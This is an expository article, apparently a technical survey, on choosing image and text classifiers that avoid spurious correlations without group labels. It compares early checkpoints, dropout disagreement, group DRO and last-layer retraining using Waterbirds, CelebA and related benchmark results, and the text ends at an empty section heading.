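# Early checkpoints and dropout disagreement as ways to choose models that avoid spurious correlations without group labels

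## The problem, the group labels and the two signals

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the true answer. Image classifiers learn such patterns easily. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, most pictures of a tench (a freshwater fish) also show the angler holding it, so a network can classify many of them correctly by recognising the angler. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital. Such a classifier scores well on average because the pattern usually holds, but it fails on images where the pattern doesn't hold.

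Engineers usually train many versions of a model and keep one, so choosing the right version is part of avoiding spurious correlations. The standard way is to compare the versions on cases where the correlation doesn't hold, but somebody has to label those cases first. Two signals that take little compute might replace the labels. One comes from a copy of the model saved early in training, and the other from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. Most of the well-known experiments with these signals were about repairing a model, so applying their results to choosing one takes some care.

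### Waterbirds and three other benchmarks

Much of the evidence comes from a dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards and so on) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over an ocean or a lake and 95% of the landbirds in a forest, with the backgrounds swapped for the rest. The background is the spurious feature. A group is all the images that share a class and a background, which gives four groups, with the counts that LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, list:

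| Group | Training images | Validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 |

The minority groups are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, whose backgrounds are typical of the other class. They make up 240 of the 4,795 training images, so a model that used only the background would still classify 95% of the training set correctly.

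Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the training set. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a common image network, this way until it fitted the training data. It reached 97.3% average test accuracy but 60.0% on its worst group. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) still reports a large gap for a Waterbirds classifier, with 97.3% accuracy on landbirds on land and 56.5% on waterbirds on land.

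Unlike the training column of the table, the validation column shows half the birds in each class on land and half on water. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the validation set because accuracy on a handful of images is too noisy to be useful, and they could do so because they were making the images themselves. They warn that a validation set would normally be a random sample of the available training data and just as skewed. At the training proportions, the 266 validation waterbirds would include about 13 on land instead of 133. Anyone who tests a label-free selection method on Waterbirds therefore starts with a validation set that required group labels to build.

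The other three benchmarks have no such help.

CelebA is a dataset of celebrity photographs. The task is to predict whether the person is blond, and gender is the spurious feature. Of the 162,770 training images, 22,880 show blond women and 1,387 show blond men. The validation set has only 182 images of blond men, so worst-group accuracy measured on it is based on a small sample.

The task in CivilComments is to predict whether an online comment is toxic. The spurious feature is any mention of a demographic identity, such as a religion, a race or a gender, and a model may wrongly flag harmless remarks like "As a Christian, I will not be patronizing any of those businesses." *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark collection, reports that standard training reaches 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% in the worst group. The correlation is weaker than in Waterbirds: about 16% of training comments that mention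 an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the others. The dataset is used in two versions, and accuracies from one are not comparable with accuracies from the other. One version has 16 overlapping groups, a toxic and a non-toxic group for each of eight identities, while the other merges the identities and has four groups.

In MultiNLI, the model has to decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the sentences tended to use words like "never" and "nothing" when they wanted a contradiction, so 76% of the training pairs with a negation word are contradictions, against 30% of the pairs without one. Splitting each of the three classes by whether the pair has a negation word gives six groups. The smallest group, in which the second sentence contains a negation word and follows from the first, has 1,521 of the 206,175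 training pairs.

### Worst-group accuracy and model selection

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy a model has on any group. For a model *f* and a set of groups *G*,

$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_{g \in G} \Pr\big(f(x) = y \mid g\big)$$

where *x* is an input from group *g* and *y* its true label. Computing it requires group labels, the annotations that say which group each example belongs to. Class labels alone won't do: they identify an image as a waterbird but leave out what is behind it.

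Model selection means choosing among candidates by a score on validation data, which the candidates did not train on. The candidates may be copies of one network from different moments in training, or networks trained with different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate that the engineer fixes beforehand), or the products of different methods. The choice of score can decide the outcome. Take 100 validation waterbirds, 90 on water and 10 on land, and two models:

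| | On water (90) | On land (10) | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 40% | 89.5% | 40% |
| Model B | 90% | 80% | 89.0% | 80% |

Choosing by average accuracy selects model A, which is half a point better on that measure, while choosing by worst-group accuracy selects model B, which is right twice as often on waterbirds on land.

Which model has the higher average accuracy depends on the share *m* of waterbirds that stand on land. Model A averages 95 − 55*m* and model B averages 90 − 10*m*, so A is ahead only while *m* is below one ninth. On an evenly split validation set like the one in Waterbirds, A would average 67.5% and B 85%, so selecting by average accuracy would pick the better model without group labels. A selection rule that works on Waterbirds may therefore work because of that balance.

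Group labels are often hard to get. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Just Train Twice* that for toxicity detection, someone has to label every comment with all the identities it mentions. For attributes such as ethnicity or sexual orientation, collecting the labels may be impossible. Models can be selected by average validation accuracy instead, but every method compared in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) did worse when selected this way.

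### Checkpoints and dropout

A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at any point in training. An early checkpoint is saved well before training ends, perhaps after one epoch (one pass through the training data). The converged model is the network at the end of training, when the training loss is close to its minimum. In their Waterbirds experiments, Sagawa and colleagues used 300 epochs for the converged model and one epoch for the early checkpoint.

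Early checkpoints could help here because networks tend to fit simple patterns first. Telling water from forest is easier than telling a gull from a crow, so a model after one epoch may rely mostly on the background and start to use the bird only later. If so, the background should be misleading in many of the images on which the early checkpoint and the converged model give different predictions. The early-stop disagreement is the difference between these two predictions. How well it picks out such images has to be tested, and the result may vary between datasets.

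Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting during training. For each input, it randomly decides whether to set the output of each unit in a layer to zero. Each input therefore passes through a different random part of the network, which makes the network less likely to rely on any single unit. Engineers normally turn dropout off at prediction time, so the same input always gives the same answer.

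Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed keeping dropout on at test time. The same input goes through the network several times with different units missing, so the outputs vary. Their average is the prediction, and their spread measures the model's uncertainty. A classifier's predicted probability is a poor measure of uncertainty because a network can put nearly all its probability on one class for an input unlike anything in its training data. Gal and Ghahramani support the method by proving that training with dropout before every weight layer approximates inference in a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that provides proper uncertainty estimates.

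Dropout disagreement, a simpler measure related to that spread, is the difference between the prediction with all units active and a prediction with some switched off. The proof applies to it only loosely. LaBonte and colleagues, for instance, apply dropout only at prediction time and only in the last layer, instead of training the whole network with it. Being uncertain is also different from relying on a spurious feature. A network that has learned "forest means landbird" through hundreds of redundant units may classify a gull in a bamboo forest as a landbird whichever units are switched off, so dropout disagreement would be low even though the prediction is wrong.

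### Group DRO and last-layer retraining

Researchers judge label-free methods against two that use group labels openly. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) needs the labels on the whole training set. Where standard training minimises the average loss over all examples, group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g \in G} \; L_g(\theta)$$

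Here *θ* is the network's parameters and *L<sub>g</sub>*(*θ*) is its average loss over the training examples in group *g*. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it when that group's loss is high, and scales each training step by the weight of the example's group.

Group DRO does little for a network that can memorise its training set. Once every training example has a loss near zero, so does every group, and group DRO has no high-loss group to prioritise. On CelebA, group DRO and standard training both ended at 41.1% worst-group accuracy when run to convergence with ordinary settings. Group DRO needs something to stop the network from fitting the data perfectly, such as early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights. With that and tuning on group-labelled validation data, it reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA,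 compared with 63.7% and 47.8% for standard training with the same kind of tuning.

Last-layer retraining takes much less computation. A classifier of this type has many layers that turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and a final linear layer that turns the features into a class. Last-layer retraining leaves the features unchanged and refits only the final layer, using data held out from the original training.

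It can work because a model's features are often better than its predictions. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a standard model on Waterbirds, and its worst-group accuracy was 73.8%. That rose to 93.7% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. Even a model trained without minority examples went from 38.4% to 94%. These networks had learned what the birds look like, but their final layers gave the background too much weight.

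Kirichenko and colleagues built on this finding with deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains the last layer on a group-balanced set. They keep every held-out example from the smallest group, randomly cut the other groups to the same size, and fit the last layer to what remains. They repeat this ten times with different random cuts and average the resulting weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. DFR needs group labels only for the validation set, which is smaller than the training set.

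The balance of the held-out data seems to matter more than the retraining. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found no gain over standard training when the held-out data were as imbalanced as the training data. Consistent with this, LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer on validation data they had not deliberately balanced, and worst-group accuracy rose from 72.4% to 87.5% on Waterbirds, where the validation set was already balanced, but only from 44.1% to 45.4% on CelebA.

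### Three jobs for a signal

An early checkpoint or a disagreement score can replace group labels in three ways, and evidence for one is easy to confuse with evidence for another.

An engineer can stop training early and use that checkpoint as the final model. Dropout disagreement can't be used this way because it is a number attached to an example.

These signals can be used to choose examples for retraining. In Just Train Twice, Liu and colleagues train a first model briefly, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and train a second model in which those examples count many times over. Averaged over four benchmarks, this closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between standard training and group DRO. They chose the examples without group labels but used group labels on the validation set for tuning. Selective last-layer finetuning applies the same idea to the final layer alone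 and can choose its examples by disagreement.

Another approach is to divide the validation set and compare candidate models on the parts. In *Boosting subgroup performance without any group annotations*, Bardenhagen, Tifrea and Yang (2021) stop a model after one epoch and treat the validation examples it misclassifies as the minority group. Each part is a pseudo-group, and they select the candidate with the best accuracy on its worst pseudo-group. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) sorts validation examples by their true class and the class a deliberately biased model predicts, then scores each candidate by its average or minimum accuracy over the resulting cells.

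A final model should rely on the spurious feature as little as possible, but a model used to find the minority groups through its mistakes should rely on it heavily. After one epoch of standard training on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues' network had 93.8% average test accuracy but 6.7% on its worst group, compared with 60.0% for the converged model. The early network is close to useless as a final model, but it looks promising for detecting minority groups because it also misclassified about 93% of its worst group on the training set.

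Picking examples and dividing the validation set are closer to each other, but a signal good enough for one may be too crude for the other. Suppose an early checkpoint marks out a pseudo-group of 20 validation waterbirds, of which 8 stand on land. As a retraining set, that would be a great improvement, because 40% of its waterbirds stand on land, compared with 5% of the training waterbirds. But the same pseudo-group could lead to the wrong choice between model B from the example above, with 90% accuracy on water and 80% on land, and a model C with 95% and 76%. B is better on the true worst group, but C scores 87.4% on the pseudo-group and B 86%, if each model's accuracies are the same there as elsewhere. B would score higher only if more than five in nine of the pseudo-group stood on land. Against model A, which is far worse on land, one in nine was enough. The closer the candidates are,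 the larger the share of the pseudo-group that has to stand on land, and late in a tuning run the candidates are often close.

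## What group labels add to model selection

A signal that replaces group labels in model selection has to be compared with both worst-group accuracy computed from real labels and average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels and which most training scripts already compute. The signal is useful only if it picks better models than average accuracy does, and it can gain roughly as much as real labels would. Published estimates of the gain from real labels range from almost nothing to more than 50 points of worst-group accuracy, mostly because they compare different things.

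### Standard training

*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* reports results for standard training with and without group labels in validation in its main table. Worst-group accuracy is 86.7% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA with the labels, and 72.6% and 47.2% without them.

The differences of 14 and 31 points may not reflect only the value of the labels, because the rows come from different papers. The first row is a result from Bardenhagen and colleagues, while the second has no source mark and is presumably a new run. The two teams may have searched different learning rates or compared different numbers of checkpoints.

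Other results for standard training suggest that such details matter a great deal. Sagawa and colleagues, who also tuned it with group labels, got 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists 69.1% and 62.6%, taken from an earlier benchmark. The three results that relied on group labels span 23 points on Waterbirds and 30 on CelebA, and two of the three Waterbirds figures are lower than the 72.6% reached without labels. The gap between the two rows is therefore not a controlled estimate.

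### Repair methods on CelebA

The effect looks larger for methods that try to remove the spurious correlation. Arefin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations*, collected worst-group accuracies on CelebA for models selected by average validation accuracy. The right-hand column adds their figures for selection with group labels, where they have them:

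| Method | Selected by average accuracy | Selected with group labels |
|---|---|---|
| LfF | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| CVaR DRO | 36.1% | – |
| Just Train Twice | 40.6% | 81.5% |
| Standard training | 47.7% | – |
| DivDis | 55.0% | – |
| MaskTune | 78.0% | – |
| CoBalT | 81.1% | 88.0% |

LfF (Learning from Failure) trains two networks side by side and gives the second more weight on examples that are hard for the first. CVaR DRO focuses training on the individual examples with the highest loss. DivDis trains several classifiers that disagree with one another. MaskTune takes a standard model, hides the image regions it relied on, and trains it further. CoBalT is Arefin and colleagues' own method.

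When models are selected by average accuracy, without group labels, LfF, CVaR DRO and Just Train Twice all do worse than standard training. Arefin and colleagues call MaskTune the notable exception, although DivDis also beats standard training, by seven points.

Arefin and colleagues copied these baselines from the 2022 paper that introduced MaskTune. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* cites that same paper for the same point, so the papers amount to one piece of evidence. The original table may also mix results from different runs. LfF has an average accuracy of 85.1% both when selected by average accuracy and when selected with group labels, and Just Train Twice has 88.0% and 88.1%. A model chosen for its average accuracy shouldn't trail standard training by ten points on that measure, so the averages probably belong to the models selected with group labels. That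 would not affect the worst-group column, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact numbers. The direction of the effect does agree with Idrissi and colleagues' results in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*.

### The same candidates under different rules

CoBalT allows a cleaner comparison. The method splits each training image into regions and clusters them into recurring concepts, such as trees or water, without human labels. A separate classifier then trains on batches in which rare combinations of concept and class appear more often than in the data. Arefin and colleagues used three different rules to decide when to stop this training. The inferred groups in the second row are all the combinations of a class and a discovered concept. The last column covers handwritten digits whose colour is the spurious feature.

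| Stopping rule | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group, human labels | 90.6 ± 0.7 | 88.0 ± 2.5 | 79.0 ± 4.3 |
| Worst group, inferred | 89.0 ± 1.6 | 89.2 ± 1.2 | 73.5 ± 2.1 |
| Average accuracy | 90.6 ± 0.7 | 81.1 ± 2.7 | 74.5 ± 2.0 |

On Waterbirds, selecting models by average accuracy did as well as using human group labels, as expected given its balanced validation set. On CelebA, where the validation set is as skewed as the training set, selecting by average accuracy did seven points worse than using human labels, and using inferred groups closed that gap. The digit results are harder to interpret because the results with human labels vary so much between runs. CelebA is the only proper test here of a substitute for human labels, and the substitute that worked came from clustering image regions, not from a checkpoint or dropout.

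Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, measured the cost of missing labels for several methods at once. They define a "price of unawareness":

$$\text{PoU} = \frac{\max_{\gamma \in \Gamma} \text{WGA}_{\text{test}}(f_\gamma)}{\text{WGA}_{\text{test}}(f_{\hat\gamma})}$$

Here Γ is the set of hyperparameter settings the engineer tries, *f<sub>γ</sub>* is the model trained with setting *γ*, and *γ̂* is the setting with the highest average validation accuracy. A value of 1 means that selecting by average accuracy lost nothing. On Waterbirds, they reweighted the validation images to the training proportions so the balanced validation set couldn't help.

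The next table gives worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds. Multiplying the first column by the price gives the approximate figure for the best candidate.

| Method | Chosen by average accuracy | Mean of all candidates | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 44.9% | 27.2% | about 46% |
| LfF | 51.1% | 51.7% | about 68% |
| Just Train Twice | 44.5% | 49.6% | about 60% |
| MaskTune | 35.7% | 46.8% | about 54% |

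For standard training, selecting by average accuracy picks a model far better than the typical candidate and only about a point below the best one. For the repair methods, it is useless or harmful. Choosing a setting at random would have done better than selecting by average accuracy, on average by five points for Just Train Twice and eleven for MaskTune.

The drops on CelebA vary more by method. LfF falls from about 67% to 40%, Just Train Twice from about 47% to 38%, and MaskTune only from about 40% to 37%. Standard training again loses almost nothing.

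The ratio overstates what group labels would add to the choice of hyperparameters, because its numerator is the best result on the test set, which no validation rule is guaranteed to find. But it leaves out what group labels would add to the choice of checkpoint, because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues stopped every run by validation accuracy, including the runs of the best candidates. For standard training, better checkpoint choice could be a large part of the labels' value.

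MaskTune's 37% on CelebA is also far below the 78.0% in the earlier table. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used a smaller network and 15% of the training images, which may explain much of the difference. But they also avoided reusing published hyperparameters, because earlier researchers might have used group labels to choose them. A method that reuses such hyperparameters can benefit from group labels even if it uses none itself.

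Their own proposal, TAB, has no additional hyperparameters to select. It records the loss of every training example at every epoch, splits each class into two clusters based on these histories, and repeats examples from the smaller cluster until the two are the same size. It uses the whole history because a single checkpoint gets worse at identifying minority examples as training goes on, and at a different speed on each dataset. TAB reaches 55.9% on Waterbirds and 40.0% on CelebA. Its price is 1 by definition because there is only one candidate, but this also rules out selecting a better model, and the best LfF candidate scored about 12 points higher on Waterbirds and 27 on CelebA.

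### Why average accuracy picks the wrong model

A group counts towards average accuracy only in proportion to its size. The 182 blond men in CelebA's validation set make up 0.9% of its 19,867 images, so raising a model's accuracy on them from 40% to 90% adds less than half a percentage point to its average accuracy. A model that instead classified 92 more of the other 19,685 images correctly would have a higher average.

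Because minority groups have little weight in average accuracy, it is insensitive to failures on them. It is also misleading because the spurious feature improves accuracy on a validation set drawn from the same source as the training set. Delzer and Bender (2026) give an extreme example in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They trained a network to classify the brightness of a small square in synthetic images, with the background's brightness as the spurious feature. The background indicated the right class in 98% of the images. The network had 97.5% average validation accuracy but 1.8% worst-group accuracy on the test set.

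The same mechanism explains why repair methods lose so much more than standard training. Their hyperparameters usually control how strongly they intervene. Just Train Twice, for example, has a setting for how many times to count each misclassified example, and a value of one gives standard training. Settings that change little produce models that still use the background and so have the highest average accuracy, which means that selecting by average accuracy tends to pick the weakest intervention. The candidates from standard training nearly all rely on the background, so selecting among them by average accuracy can do little damage.

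Early stopping makes the problem worse when it relies on average accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that, for many epochs of training on Waterbirds, a network's accuracy on the minority groups kept rising while its accuracy on the majority groups fell before recovering. They interpret this as the network unlearning the background. Average accuracy also fell because the majority groups dominate it. An engineer who stops training when average validation accuracy begins to fall will keep a checkpoint from before the unlearning.

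### When the smallest group is too small to measure

Group labels fix the weighting, but worst-group accuracy then depends on however many examples the smallest group has. If a model's true accuracy on a group is *p* and the validation set has *n* examples from it, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a group of 10 examples and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10) = 0.126, or nearly 13 points. The measured accuracy can also change only in steps of 10 points. If the model gets 8 of the 10 right, an exact 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from 44% to 97%.

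| Examples in the group | Where that number occurs | Standard error at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Minority groups in Delzer and Bender's validation sets | 28 points |
| 10 | The worked example | 13 points |
| 13 | Waterbirds on land, at training proportions | 11 points |
| 133 | Waterbirds on land, in the actual validation set | 3.5 points |
| 182 | Blond men in CelebA's validation set | 3 points |

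Comparing two models combines the noise in both scores. If one model has a true accuracy of 80% on the group, another has 70%, and their mistakes are independent, the better model scores higher on 10 examples only 60% of the time. They tie 18% of the time, and the worse model wins the remaining 22%. Real candidates often fail on the same images, which makes them easier to compare, but searching over many candidates makes selection less reliable. Among 20 independent candidates that are all 70% accurate, there is a 96% chance that at least one gets 9 or 10 right, so the winner can look excellent even when it is no better than the rest.

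Under the same assumption of independent mistakes, the smallest group would need more than 500 examples for a five-point difference between two models to be twice its standard error. The smallest groups in the Waterbirds and CelebA validation sets are well below that size. Labelling only a small part of the validation data takes less work, but a random 1% of CelebA's validation set would contain about two blond men.

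To test this situation, Delzer and Bender cut most of their datasets down to 800 training and 200 validation images, which left 2 validation images in each minority group. They selected models by the mean of the four group accuracies, which is steadier than the minimum, but a single minority image still moved the mean by 12.5 points.

One of the methods Delzer and Bender tuned, P-ClArC, removes the direction that represents the spurious feature from the network's activations at a chosen layer. For one version of the blond-hair task, layer 1 did best on the validation set, but layer 6 did best on the test set. On the synthetic squares, the same layer was best on both sets. They suggest that two images may be enough to represent a group when only brightness varies, but not when the group is blond men.

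Their medical dataset, microscope images of ovarian follicles, comes closer to the group of 10, with about 12 validation images in its smallest group. The spurious feature is the follicle's size. The P-ClArC model they selected had a mean group accuracy of 76.6% on the test set, while another candidate that differed in one hyperparameter had 81.1%.

Wrong group labels did more damage to selection than to training in at least one case. Delzer and Bender also inferred labels by clustering heatmaps of what the network had relied on. For a smile-detection task with a watermark as the spurious feature, only 20% of the images this procedure assigned to one of the minority groups belonged there. RR-ClArC, a method that penalises sensitivity to the spurious feature, then had a mean group accuracy of 57.0%, compared with 68.7% with true labels. Training with the inferred labels had still produced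 a model that came close to the true-label result, but it ranked twelfth on validation and so was not selected. Selection with pseudo-groups from an early checkpoint carries the same risk.

### Group labels in published comparisons

Some researchers still use group labels to choose the final checkpoint, even for methods that don't need them in training. Park and colleagues classify standard training, mixup (which trains on blends of two examples) and focal loss (which gives easy examples less weight) as using no group labels for training or validation. Yet they state that they chose the best checkpoint of every method by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels, following the protocol of a 2023 benchmark. Their paper shows that the practice continued into late 2025, but not how common it is.

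Using group labels to select models for every method allows a fair comparison of training methods, but the results are a poor guide for someone who has no group labels. Park and colleagues list Just Train Twice at 70.0% on CelebA, compared with 40.6% in the table of models selected by average accuracy.

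## Using an early checkpoint as the final model

The easiest way to choose a model without group labels would be to stop training early, at a point fixed in advance, and keep that checkpoint. Two well-known tendencies of neural networks lead to opposite predictions about whether this helps minority groups.

A large network can fit all 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set by memorising details peculiar to each image, which doesn't help it classify new waterbirds on land. If this memorisation causes low worst-group accuracy, stopping before it happens should raise that accuracy. But networks also tend to learn the background before the bird, so an early checkpoint may rely on the background even more than the converged model does. In that case, stopping early should lower worst-group accuracy.

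### Early stopping with standard training and group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues ran the experiment that separates these predictions. They trained networks to convergence with ordinary settings, then again with a very strong penalty on large weights, and again with early stopping. The penalty was 10,000 times its usual strength on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. Early stopping meant one epoch instead of 300 on Waterbirds, one instead of 50 on CelebA, and three instead of 20 on MultiNLI, where the network was BERT, a pretrained language model. They did all this with both standard training and group DRO, and measured worst-group accuracy on the test set:

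| Dataset | Setting | Standard training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Converged | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| | Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Converged | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| | Strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Converged | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Early stopping did not help standard training on any of the three datasets. It lowered worst-group accuracy by 53 points on Waterbirds and 16 on CelebA, although average accuracy on CelebA fell by only 0.2. The 0.3-point gain on MultiNLI is well within the noise. With group DRO, early stopping raised worst-group accuracy by 9 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI. The common advice that early stopping improves worst-group accuracy is true of group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training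 set.

The training accuracies show why. On Waterbirds, standard training to convergence gave a worst-group accuracy 40 points higher on the training set than on the test set. After one epoch, the two accuracies were 7.1% and 6.7%. Early stopping had prevented memorisation, but the network had learned almost nothing about that group. A network that can't fit every example has to do badly on some, and standard training lets it do badly on the smallest groups because they add least to the average loss. Group DRO doesn't allow this. The strong weight penalty also limited memorisation and left worst-group accuracy low.

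The 7.1% probably understates how well the network did on its training images by the end of the epoch. Networks rarely do better on new images than on their training images, but this one's average accuracy was 86.2% in training and 93.8% in testing. Sagawa and colleagues' code may therefore have recorded the training figures while the network was still improving. The test accuracy of 6.7% isn't affected.

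One epoch is an extreme choice, though. With 128 images per batch, an epoch of Waterbirds is only 38 weight updates, and a checkpoint from the middle of training could be better than both the one-epoch checkpoint and the converged model. Sagawa and colleagues searched for such a checkpoint when they tuned standard training over epochs and penalty strengths. Their tuned results are only 3.7 points above the converged model on Waterbirds, 6.7 on CelebA and 0.7 on MultiNLI. Some of that gain may come from the penalty, and the sampling error on the CelebA figure alone is 3.7 points. So in this setup, even an engineer who used group labels to choose the stopping point would have gained little. Bardenhagen and colleagues' much higher figure for Waterbirds suggests that choosing a checkpoint can help more in other setups, but it relied on group labels too.

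### Why the background comes first

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, measured the order of learning directly. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and, every few epochs, showed it images of landbirds on land as the whole image, the bird alone and the background alone. The network's output for the background levelled off much sooner than its output for the bird.

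The most detailed theory of this order comes from Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*. They analyse a network with two layers whose inputs are the sum of a core feature (the bird), a spurious feature (the background) and noise. At the very start of training, such a network behaves almost like a linear model. After *t* steps, and leaving out small error terms and a shared constant, the two features contribute

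$$\text{core: } \; t\,\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{spurious: } \; t\,\|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}$$

to the output for class *c*. Here ‖*v<sub>c</sub>*‖ and ‖*v<sub>s</sub>*‖ are the strengths of the two features, *n* is the number of training examples, *n<sub>c</sub>* the number in class *c*, and *n<sub>c,s</sub>* and *n<sub>c′,s</sub>* the numbers with the spurious feature in class *c* and in the other class.

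In Waterbirds, the background needs to be only slightly stronger than the bird to contribute more. The training set has 1,113 waterbirds. Of these, 1,057 are on water, compared with 184 landbirds on water, a difference of 873. Water therefore contributes more than the bird once its squared strength is about 1.3 times the bird's (1,113/873).

Slightly later in training, the network's reliance on each feature depends on how noisy that feature is relative to its strength. Yang and colleagues prove that if the spurious feature is much less noisy than the core feature, it determines the network's output on majority examples almost alone. The loss on those examples is then close to zero, so they contribute little to learning the core feature, and the network later fits the few minority examples by memorising them. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) similarly describes how a spurious correlation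 combined with memorisation drives the training loss to zero before the network has learned more meaningful patterns.

The two predictions at the start of this section are therefore about different stages of the same run. Memorisation is a problem at the end of training. Stopping early avoids it, but at that stage the network depends on the background and has barely started to learn the bird's features.

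Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, work out how much a spurious feature slows the learning of the core feature. Suppose the network has learned only the background, which points to the right class in a share *λ* of the training examples. The best it can do is to give that class a probability of *λ*. Its remaining error is then 1 − *λ* on the majority and *λ* on the minority, or 2*λ*(1 − *λ*) on average. An untrained network that gives each class a probability of one half has an average error of ½. The gradient, which drives learning, is proportional to this error, so the gradient for the core feature shrinks by a factor of

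$$\frac{2\lambda(1-\lambda)}{1/2} = 4\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

At the 95% correlation in Waterbirds, the factor is 0.19, so the network learns about the bird roughly a fifth as fast as it would if backgrounds were random.

When Qiu and colleagues gave small networks an unlimited supply of fresh examples, the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even at a correlation of 99%. This result argues for training longer. But real training sets are finite, and on limited data the networks did worse the more slowly the core feature emerged. Longer training also did not remove the spurious feature. At high correlations, its weights stayed large after the network had learned the core feature.

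Fazla and Hashemi derive a condition for when an early network will do worse than chance on minority examples. If *α* is the share of training examples in the majority, and *β<sub>s</sub>* and *β<sub>c</sub>* are the strengths of the spurious and core features, it is

$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$$

When it holds, for a period at the start of training the expected loss is below log 2 for every majority example and above log 2 for every minority example. Log 2, about 0.69, is the loss from giving each of two classes a probability of one half. This fits the 6.7% on Waterbirds, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

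The condition is much easier to meet on some datasets than on others. On Waterbirds, *α* is 95%, so the background has to be only 1.1 times as strong as the bird. On CivilComments, if the majority is toxic comments that mention an identity and harmless ones that don't, *α* is 62% and the spurious feature would have to be 4.3 times as strong. On CelebA, with blond women and non-blond men as the majority, *α* is 55% and gender would have to be nearly 10 times as strong as hair colour. Yet Sagawa and colleagues' early network got only 25.0% accuracy on blond men, so something besides gender probably contributes. Class imbalance is an obvious candidate, because only 15% of the training images show blond people, and a network that tends to predict "not blond" will misclassify blond men whatever it has learned about gender.

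### SPARE

Based on their theory, Yang and colleagues propose SPARE, a method that uses the early checkpoint as a reference model rather than as the final model. If the background dominates the early output, waterbirds on land should get visibly different outputs from waterbirds on water. SPARE therefore trains a network for an epoch or two, clusters the examples of each class by the network's output, and then samples the small clusters more often in further training.

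| Dataset | Standard training | SPARE | Epoch used for clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 91.6% | 2 |
| CelebA | 47.7% | 90.3% | 1 |
| UrbanCars | 28.4% | 76.9% | 2 |

The figures are worst-group accuracies. UrbanCars has two spurious features at once, the background and an object beside the car.

SPARE still requires choosing the epoch. On these benchmarks, Yang and colleagues chose between the first two epochs by how well the clusters recovered the true groups in the validation set, which requires group labels. They report that competing methods search a wider range, anywhere from epoch 1 to epoch 60. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, objects to early-training signals in general mainly because they depend on a well-chosen epoch.

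Yang and colleagues also tried SPARE without a group-labelled validation set, on a nine-class subset of ImageNet. They used their own judgement in place of the labels, looking at the clusters from epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8 and noticing that the network associated green leaves with insects. Accuracy on the minority group of frogs rose from 80.8% to 92.3%. The groups took longer to separate because this network had no pretraining. The clear example came from epoch 8, so a fixed rule of one or two epochs would have been too early.

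### When a network learns both features together

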